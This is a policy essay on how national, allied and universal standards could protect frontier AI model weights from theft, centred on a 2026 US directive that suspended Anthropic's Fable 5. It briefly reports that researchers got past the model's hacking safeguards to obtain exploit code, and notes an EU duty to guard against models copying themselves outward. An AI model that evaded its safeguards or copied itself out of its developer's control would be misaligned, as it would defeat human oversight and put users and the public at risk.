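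### What a national regime could look like

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of how the United States might enforce a standard. The researchers looked at how the country already makes private organisations protect dangerous or sensitive things, such as nuclear reactors, chemical plants, the electricity grid, medical records and payment cards. They count seven such regimes but list eight. In early 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mainly to learn which protections companies found hardest and where government could help.

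The regimes that worked all had a body with the authority and staff to run them, clear requirements, some way to check compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied. Mitch and colleagues also found that regimes were easier to accept when they demanded more of riskier organisations and consulted the people they regulated. They used these findings to draw up four options for AI.

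| Option | Why a company would comply | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | Penalties, and in the end an order to suspend operations | High | High | High |
| Approval for sales to the federal government | It wants federal contracts | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | It wants to protect its reputation | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
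| Self-regulation with government help | It sees a commercial benefit | Low | Low | Low |

The legal option would need an act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department. Developers would register their models, submit a security plan and report on risks every quarter. Government hackers would test the defences. Mitch and colleagues think this is the only option that could force companies to prepare for attacks by other states, but they don't recommend it outright. They say strict rules may be warranted if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, while a lighter scheme may be enough if it probably can't. They also warn that strict rules could shut out small firms and help competitors in China.

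The ratings in the table are the researchers' own judgements. Political bargaining shaped each regime they studied, and they caution against copying any of these regimes. Every case is American, because they wanted lessons for American policymakers. The study is good evidence that a national regime needs inspectors and penalties, but it can't show whether a national regime works better than an international one.

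National regimes can also be fragile. One of RAND's cases, a set of anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants, lapsed in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew it.

### From controls on weights to the order of June 2026

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first US control written for model weights. It would have required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Open-weight models were exempt. Companies had until mid-May to comply. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, recounts that two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The licence requirement would have done little against spies anyway, because it applied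 only to companies that knowingly moved their weights.

For a year after that, the federal government mostly left developers alone. That changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026. The White House prepared an executive order in May but postponed it at the last moment (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). President Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. The main change, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, was that the government would get up to 30 days with a new model instead of 90. Some in the industry had wanted 14.

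The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

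The order's stated aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it contains no rule on how well a developer must guard its model weights. Its only security requirements for frontier models apply while the government has access to those models.

### The Fable 5 directive

A week later Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that would use it to defend their systems. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

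Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the release. It forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either version without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by News Times. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

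Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would comply but thought the order was a misunderstanding. The government had described its evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. The company argued that if such a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

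Administration officials gave a different account, saying that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to take it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the directive before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, according to S&P Global (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, was responsible for the evaluation. Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law didn't require them to.

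The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use the model again. The list included more than 100 American institutions, Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, saying his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

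In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary security standard for the industry. It also reported that all eight other models it tested, some much weaker than Fable 5, could write the same exploit code.

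The Commerce Department published no assessment, so outsiders must rely mainly on the account of a company with a strong interest in the outcome. Even so, the remedy doesn't match the stated concern very well. Lutnick's letter was about foreign spies, but the new filter treats every user alike, and Anthropic announced no new way to tell foreigners from Americans.

The legal basis was also shaky. The Commerce Department had often used private letters like this to restrict chip sales to China. Applying one to remote use of a model was new, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For years the department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. One provision Lutnick cited covers military intelligence in named countries, yet he applied it to every foreigner. An Anthropic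 customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

### Controlling access is not preventing theft

The Fable 5 case is the most forceful use of national power over a frontier model so far, but it had little to do with theft of model weights. The directive concerned who could send questions to a model and read its answers. Anthropic's customers never had the weights, which stayed on its servers and those of its cloud partners throughout. Switching off the service on the evening of 12 June would not have stopped a spy who was already copying them.

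Controlling access matters for other reasons. It can keep criminals from renting a dangerous tool, and it makes distillation harder. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the Commerce Department will use distillation to defend its reading of the law. One part of the directive did relate to theft: the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may work directly with the weights. But the ban was based on citizenship, regardless of how trustworthy the employees were or what they could access, and it was the first part Lutnick dropped.

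By its own reasoning, the government should have worried more about theft of the model's weights. Amazon's method bypassed Fable 5's safeguards for a narrow task, while someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards entirely. Yet the government stopped a worldwide service within hours over the bypass and, as far as is publicly known, has no comparable rule on how developers must store weights.

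### What became of the framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August 2026, roughly on schedule, and the White House kept it private. Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with the most advanced abilities and some risk to national security, but defines neither term. While the government reviews a model, it must store it in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log who does. These are sensible precautions against theft, but again they apply only to the government's access, not to the developer's own copies. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release, though a thief might prefer a model that the company had been using internally for months.

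The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Critics with different politics doubt that it is voluntary. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) suggests that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. Kessler more or less confirmed it when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This is encouraging in one respect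 for supporters of strong national standards, because the government can evidently make developers comply. So far, though, it has used that power to decide who may use a model, not to make anyone secure one.

### State laws and bills in Congress

Two states have passed laws that include light security requirements for AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets each large developer choose the level of protection in the framework it publishes. Developers must report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report espionage under that provision. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of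 up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure, which Arnold thought inadequate against spies.

Several federal bills would go further. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which Arnold supported as a first step, would have the NSA write a security playbook for the most sensitive AI systems, collecting the government's knowledge of threats and defences in one place. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control the use of restricted technology over the internet, a power that Lutnick assumed in his letter it already had. The Center for American Progress cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the most capable models by statute, and wants any power to restrict a model to come with public disclosure and judicial review. None of these bills would by itself create the inspected and enforceable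 standard that RAND rated highest for security, although the NSA playbook could supply much of its technical content.

### China's own rules

China has more compulsory security regulation than the United States, but little of its public regulation was written to protect model weights. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies whose services could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and much of the assessment involves checking for banned political content.

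Under an older and more relevant scheme, Chinese law requires organisations to grade their computer networks on a five-level scale and protect them accordingly. Networks at level three or above need regular outside testing. The scale resembles RAND's, but RAND grades a system by the attacker it should stop, while the Chinese scheme grades it by the harm its failure would do to citizens, public order and national security. A developer's network could therefore be graded at a high level without anyone checking whether it could stop the NSA.

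On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad. It would not need permission to let foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open release or papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

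The draft therefore follows roughly the approach of the US rule of January 2025, which controlled the transfer of closed models but not open ones. It permits what Lutnick's directive had forbidden. Like both American measures, it mainly binds companies that follow the law and does little to stop theft. But it shows that each government will act without waiting for the other when it thinks its technology is at risk.

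### Developers abroad, secret thresholds and allies cut off

The most obvious objection to national standards is that they don't apply beyond a country's borders, or at least beyond companies that do business with that state. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, as saying the US framework "was never going to be the right tool" for open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba.

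Defenders of national standards reply that the US government can put pressure on foreign developers in other ways, for instance by barring American companies from dealing with them or by making anyone who hosts a Chinese model liable for security breaches. The administration has considered both. Such measures may keep American companies from using a badly secured model, but they don't make its developer guard it any better or stop criminals from using a leaked copy.

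The better reply is that the most capable models are in the United States, so an American standard covers the worst leaks. This reply also doesn't depend on China doing anything unrealistic, since China has its own reasons to keep American spies away from its best models. But the reply is weaker if the gap between the two countries' models is small. A national standard would deal with most of the danger for a long time if the gap is years, but if it is months, an American model that can break into hardened networks may soon have a Chinese equivalent that American inspectors can't reach. China also has more reason to prevent theft by a rival than to prevent a leak that would mostly harm foreigners.

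Another complaint is that the June order keeps its threshold secret, so only a small group can know where it lies or whether officials apply it evenly. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can demand access to models under published law. Neither foreign governments nor American companies deciding whether to delay a launch can rely on a standard they can't read.

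The government has good reason to keep its hacking test and threshold secret. If it published the test, developers could train their models to do badly on it, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Security agencies classify similar details in other fields without much controversy. The order classified the test and the threshold but not the framework, and the case for secrecy doesn't extend to the framework. Asked why the White House wouldn't publish it, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). That isn't a security reason, and the government could publish the procedure, the rights of appeal and the rules for storing models while keeping the test questions secret, and lose very little.

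Allies' most common objection is about reliability. For 18 days in June, European companies, hospitals and security teams lost access to tools they had been using. The cause was a letter they couldn't see, about a danger nobody had explained to them. RUSI's commentary argues that such episodes push governments to build their own models or to adopt open Chinese ones, which Washington can't switch off. It mentions a group of British defence and technology firms planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and a national programme in Singapore built on Alibaba's Qwen. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* also warns that American limits could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

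These examples reflect a longer trend more than an effect of the directive. A national model takes more than two weeks to plan, and many countries have been turning to open Chinese models for years because of cost and language. The cut-off was also short, and it was the first use of a new power. Washington could probably restrict a model without the same shock if it published a process and gave some notice. The worry is still reasonable, because Lutnick claimed the right in his letter of 26 June to change the list of permitted users at any time. A foreign hospital choosing a supplier would be unwise to ignore that.

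A security standard doesn't require cutting off foreign customers. A government can make a company guard its weights closely and still let it sell the model's outputs to anyone. Good protection against theft should even make it easier to serve foreign customers, because the government has less reason to fear that the weights will be stolen. But many of these customers prefer to be served from data centres in their own countries, which means the company has to keep copies of the weights there. The US government can tell the company how to protect those copies, but it would depend on foreign police to catch a thief and on foreign agencies to vet the local staff.

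## The case for a standard shared among allies

Supporters of an allied standard want like-minded governments to agree on one set of protections for model weights kept in their countries and for the companies that develop the models. Each government would enforce the standard at home, and together they would make access to advanced models, chips or markets depend on meeting it.

### What allies would gain

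The main advantage of a shared standard is that it would cover facilities in allied countries. RAND's point that strong defences in one place don't make up for weak ones elsewhere also applies across borders. An American inspector can check a company's offices in San Francisco, but a spy may instead bribe a technician in a rented server hall abroad. Under a shared standard, the host country would vet that technician, inspect the building and prosecute any theft.

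A shared standard should cost companies less than separate national ones. If every host country wrote its own rules on encryption, staff vetting and audits, a company with data centres in ten countries could pay for ten inspections that mostly check the same things. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) argues that governments can avoid this duplication without writing identical rules. Turbov's team analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies such as NATO, the OECD and the African Union, and found that these bodies pursued similar goals for AI by different means. On this view, a government should judge a partner's rules by whether they give equivalent protection.

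Letting each country meet a shared standard in its own way works better for some subjects than others. Two countries can explain automated decisions to their citizens differently and both do it well, but a thief looks for places where one country's security is weaker than the other's. RAND's security levels, which are defined by the attackers they must withstand, could help solve this problem. Testers could try the same attacks on data centres in every member country and accept any set of measures that withstood them.

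Allies without a frontier developer would also gain a say, and they have things to bargain with. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and Britain has some of the best model testers in any government. In return for their help, these allies could ask for a vote on the rules and reliable access to the models.

Parts of a useful standard also need to stay secret, because they describe in detail how spies get in, and a rival could use that detail to plan a break-in. NATO members already follow common rules for protecting one another's classified documents, so allies could publish the main text of a standard and keep the rest in a classified annex. But allies also spy on each other. Germany complained in 2013 after reports that the NSA had monitored Angela Merkel's phone. Sharing the annex with more people also raises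 the risk of a leak.

### Access in exchange for security

The United States has already tried to trade access for security, through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May. The rule put no restrictions on chip sales to 18 allies and partners, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) gives the other terms. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send controlled weights abroad without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. In exchange, the bureau would set security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad. A company with the broadest permit to build data centres also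 had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country.

Allies had no vote on the AI diffusion rule. The 18 countries it favoured included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland, a NATO ally. The rule also extended US controls to some model weights that foreign companies had trained on chips made with American technology. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that the rule "sparked backlash from allies and partners". When the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce it, the department promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

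In March 2025, while the rule was still pending, OpenAI (2025) urged the White House to keep its three tiers of countries but admit more of them to the top tier, Tier I. This tier would include American allies and other countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and were unlikely to let chips be diverted to China. Data centres there could be required to remain under the control of companies from Tier I countries, use no Chinese equipment, and avoid ties with Chinese military and intelligence services. Tier I governments would "ideally" coordinate their rules on cybersecurity, model weight security and staff vetting. Countries with a record of allowing chips to be diverted would face stricter requirements until they improved, and China and its close partners would get no access. OpenAI also proposed a "Compact for AI", whose members would agree on common standards for protecting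 data centres and get easier access to capital and supply chains.

This is a thin security proposal. OpenAI didn't name a level of protection or an inspector, and its phrase "if any" made controls on weights optional. Most of the submission is about outselling China. In the same document, OpenAI asked the federal government to shield companies from state laws on the security of frontier models, so it was hardly asking for strict regulation. But the proposal did give countries a practical reason to comply, which most security guidance lacks.

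In practice, OpenAI and Washington have kept control of the terms of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with foreign governments. Under the security approach OpenAI has set out for the programme, nobody gets access to its models or systems without its direct approval. It reviews the risks of each new model before deploying it, and warns that some models may be unsuitable for some locations. It also consults the US officials who run export controls. These are reasonable precautions for a company protecting its most valuable property, but partner countries receive a service without helping to write the rules.

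### What allied governments have written so far

Since 2023, allied governments and institutes have produced four main texts that could inform a shared standard. They differ in how fully they address the theft of frontier weights by a state.

| Text | Theft of frontier weights by a state | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for secure AI system development (2023) | Mentions stolen weights but sets no defence against states | Nobody |
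| UK code of practice (2025) and the ETSI standard based on it | Not specifically; baseline cybersecurity for all kinds of AI | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Covers theft of weights, but doesn't name states as attackers | Companies that sign, with a binding law behind it |
| Guidance from the network of AI institutes (2026) | Not covered | Nobody |

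Britain's NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), led the work on the 2023 guidelines, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed that November. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation. They warn that an attacker might copy a model by obtaining its weights or querying it repeatedly. Most of the advice would suit any software company: think about likely attackers, check suppliers, keep logs, and ship products with safe settings. Agreement came quickly, even among countries as different as Chile, Nigeria and Singapore, probably because signing required so little of them.

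In April 2024, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) and partner agencies published more detailed allied guidance, including advice on isolating stored weights. But the guidance is aligned with a set of goals that CISA and NIST recommend to every organisation. Those goals are meant to protect against "the most common and impactful threats", and it is uncommon for an intelligence agency to spend years on one target.

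The UK code is the clearest example of one country's text becoming an international standard. DSIT, the British technology ministry, consulted between May and August 2024 on a plan to write a voluntary code and then use it as the basis for a global standard. The UK government published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) the following January and took it to ETSI, a European body that writes telecoms and technology standards. ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223 (Sotiropoulos, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*), and in early 2026 into a full European Standard. ETSI's members include Huawei and other Chinese companies.

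That may have been possible because the code deals with ordinary security. One provision of the UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* has organisations that run AI systems choose their controls partly by cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". This is sensible for a shop with a chatbot but would be a poor rule for frontier model weights, because much of the harm from a leak falls on others.

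### The EU code and its enforcers

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to a real standard for securing model weights. Companies that sign it promise to keep a register of every device and location that holds an unreleased model's weights. They must encrypt the weights, set off an alert if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device, and check the backgrounds of staff who could reach them. They must also guard against a model copying itself to outside systems. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same aims. These duties apply before release, when a thief might want a model most.

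The code's security duties end once a company publishes a model's weights. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. The exemption is sensible, but it means that each strong open-weight release, often from a Chinese developer, can remove these duties for some closed models.

The code is weakest on the most capable attackers. Each company writes its own "Security Goal", which must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors", which could include Chinese or American intelligence agencies. A company whose model could automate AI research would struggle to argue that it expected no interest from states, but it would still decide how determined a state to prepare for. It must tell the EU's AI Office how far its defences match international standards or guidance such as RAND's, so officials can see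 what it has chosen. An allied standard, if one existed, would therefore fit easily into European practice.

Signing the code is voluntary, and the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. But the code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity from every company that offers one of the most advanced models in Europe, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, which enforces this requirement, has been able to demand information and access to models, fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and require a company to withdraw a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

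On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office asked leading developers about cybersecurity, among other subjects. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

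Europe therefore has published duties on how companies guard their own weights and an office that can punish those that fail, neither of which Trump's June order provides. But the office may not have enough inspectors. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Companies may also black out parts of their reports to the office if their own country's national-security laws require it. Washington could use this to keep European officials from reading about the defences that matter most here, those against state spies.

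The drafters hoped their chapter would become a starting point for global standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it might shape what other countries expect of frontier developers. That is plausible, because a company that has built a register of its weights for EU regulators can show the same register to Japanese regulators at little extra cost.

### The network of institutes

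The international network of government AI institutes has moved in a different direction from an allied standard, although it seems a natural place to develop one. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

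The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It explains how outside testers should run tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards and doesn't go into the special problems of testing models that act as agents, such as those AISI tested on its Zero Energy network. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that agents will get particular attention next.

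None of this protects weights, but an allied standard would need it, because governments can't agree on which models deserve the tightest security until they measure danger in the same way. But the network's members don't share all their aims. NIST (2026) announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, and other members presumably advocate for theirs.

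### Outsiders, undecided states and Washington

An allied standard would leave out DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and the other Chinese developers. If one of them has the weakest security, better security at allied companies can't remove the risk it poses. There is little public evidence about how well Chinese companies guard their unreleased weights, so they may be better or worse at it than their American rivals. European law applies to any Chinese company that sells an advanced model in Europe, but many Chinese developers publish their weights, and the EU code can't protect weights that are already public. Allies could also offer chips to Chinese companies that met the standard, though this would defeat the main purpose of US chip controls.

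Some countries between the two powers might not want to join either. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), a study of South Korea, Singapore and India, argues that all three gain influence by delaying commitments, siding with each power on only some issues, and acting as go-betweens. OpenAI's terms would make this hard, because a Tier I data centre might have to give up Chinese equipment and some Chinese models. A standard that covered only the protection of model weights would require less. Singapore could protect American models to an agreed level in one building and run Alibaba's Qwen in another. If the aim is to secure as many copies of the weights as possible, a narrow standard with more members may do better than a broad one that also serves as a test of loyalty.

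Dependence on Washington is a more serious weakness. Countries will pay for better security to gain access only if meeting the standard secures it. The Fable 5 directive of June 2026 shut out every foreigner, and a British hospital or French bank had no standard it could have met to keep its service. RUSI recounts that ten days earlier Anthropic had announced wider access to Mythos, a gesture towards European organisations, on the same day that Trump signed his order giving the US government an earlier look at new models. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France that month, but they didn't discuss the directive.

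RUSI takes the episode as a reason to write shared rules, since without them each company has to bargain with Washington alone. A published standard wouldn't remove the pressure, but a company could cite it when refusing a demand. RUSI runs its own taskforce on secure access to frontier models, so it has a stake in the proposal. It concedes that standards bodies move slowly, and suggests agreeing first on what governments must disclose and what triggers a review.

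Such a standard would require the United States to give up some freedom of action, for example by promising notice and a right of appeal before it cut off a member that met the requirements. Allies could not be certain that a president would honour that promise, since a new administration can quickly drop the last one's arrangements, as happened with the Diffusion Rule. Allies could write a standard without Washington, as the EU has largely done, and rely on American companies to comply because they want to sell to them. But they would lose American intelligence on who is trying to steal the models, and most of the model weights would still be stored in buildings that only American inspectors can enter.

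### How a club can grow

Supporters reply that a standard can spread beyond its founders. Turbov gives the example of the OECD's AI principles, which the organisation adopted as non-binding in 2019. By 2024 they had become a baseline for the G20, which includes China. This is weak evidence that a security standard would spread, because the principles are general and a government can endorse them without making any company spend money.

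The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is a better precedent. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other states, and it issued forty recommendations the following year. It is not based on a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have now committed to its rules. China joined the task force in 2007.

Much of the standard's spread came from pressure on outsiders. Members reviewed one another's laws, and in 2000 the task force published a list of 15 countries and territories that it judged uncooperative. Banks in member countries then had to check business with anyone on the list more closely, which made ordinary trade slower and more expensive. Russia, which was on that first list, passed a law against money laundering in 2001, came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. Economists at the International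 Monetary Fund later estimated that even being on the task force's milder "grey list" cut the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output. Regional bodies modelled on the task force also brought in countries that would never become members of the task force itself.

An allied AI standard could copy the mutual reviews and the regional bodies fairly easily, but the pressure to comply would be harder to reproduce. Almost every country needs to do business with American and European banks, which can refuse a suspicious payment without entering the country that sent it. Chips and frontier models give allies similar leverage over states that have neither, such as a Gulf state that wants a large data centre. Allies have much less leverage over China, which trains its own models and makes some of its own chips. US export controls already cut China off from the best American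 chips, so threatening to withhold them would do little.

But governments often passed the laws the task force wanted and then did little with them, and the United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1% of the world's criminal money. A country could likewise adopt a good AI security code and still guard its servers badly. China became a member seventeen years after the task force issued its first recommendations, and at the pace AI is improving, even a third of that time could be too long.

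## The case for a standard that binds all states, China included

Supporters of a universal standard want China to help write the rules from the start, instead of waiting years for it to join an allied club. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A leaked model can do harm in every country, wherever the leak begins.
2. Developers that could leak a dangerous model exist, or soon will, in more than one bloc.
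3. So a standard that omits any of these developers leaves everyone exposed to a leak from that developer.

A partial standard could still help, but it can't reduce the risk from a careless developer it doesn't cover. If that developer is Chinese, American and allied inspectors can't do anything about it, and Beijing has the same problem with a careless company in California. States with no frontier developer also have no right now to ask how others guard their models, and a universal standard would give them one.

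### What the critics deny

Some defenders of national standards deny that dangerous developers exist outside the United States, or think they won't for years. Aschenbrenner believed in 2024 that American companies could stay years ahead if they kept their secrets. By August 2026 that view was hard to defend. That month, in China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University cited Moonshot's new open-weight model Kimi K3 as a sign that China was "no longer merely catching up". Xiao has reasons to talk up Chinese AI. But the premise that dangerous developers will soon exist outside the United States only requires that a Chinese model become dangerous soon, and a gap of months is small enough for that.

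Other critics doubt that a leak hurts everyone. People who see AI mainly as a contest between two states worry more about secret theft, which at first harms mostly the victim. Others point out that if an equally capable model will soon be free to download, a leak only makes the harm happen sooner. This is a reasonable argument against spending heavily on security, but it applies equally to national and allied standards.

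Many supporters of an allied standard accept both premises and still don't want a universal one. They say that leaving China out leaves the risk from Chinese developers in place, but that a treaty China signs and ignores might do the same. The argument for a universal standard therefore also depends on joining changing how a country's developers guard their models. If it wouldn't, allies would do better to write their own strict standard than to spend years weakening one until every state can sign. The main test of any design for a universal standard is what it could make a reluctant state do.

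### An atomic energy agency for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) draws on the two main institutions of nuclear control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes rules for the peaceful use of nuclear technology, inspects nuclear sites and helps its members benefit from the technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and its members may export nuclear material only if IAEA safeguards apply to it.

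The AI version would start with national rules. Before a very large training run, a company would have to notify its government, assess the risks and explain how it would protect the weights. An International AI Agency would then harmonize these rules across countries and monitor whether states followed them. Belfield suggests using RAND's security levels as a common measure, with more capable models needing higher levels. Like the IAEA, the agency would also help its members share the technology's benefits.

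A second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to comply. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks this could work better than the nuclear controls it is modelled on. Each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or friendly countries. A state also couldn't avoid the restriction by stockpiling chips, because they become outdated within a few years.

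Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is software, which inspectors can't weigh or lock in a vault. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of training, which requires enormous data centres and as much electricity as a city. That is a good answer if the aim is to stop companies from secretly training dangerous models, but it helps less against theft, because a thief takes the finished model and may need only a few servers to run it.

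Critics also said governments didn't agree on how dangerous frontier AI was. Belfield expected tests by government AI institutes to provide the missing evidence. Tests such as AISI's have since provided a good deal of it, at least on hacking, but no agreement has followed, so lack of evidence was probably not the main obstacle.

Even a successful agency would take time. The IAEA opened in 1957, and its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its members didn't settle on a model agreement for inspections until the early 1970s.

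Belfield doubts that China would be a member and thinks an agency of US allies is more likely, given the hostility between the two governments, China's objections to US chip controls and American fears of Chinese spying. Under the plan, China could still buy the chips if it later met the standard, as any state could. Current US controls offer it no such route. But Washington would have to decide that better-guarded Chinese models were worth letting its main rival make faster progress with those chips.

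### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states. It would check whether a country had adopted the international standard in its own law and whether its regulators could enforce it. Companies would answer only to their own government, and the organization would inspect a leading AI company only if that government asked it to.

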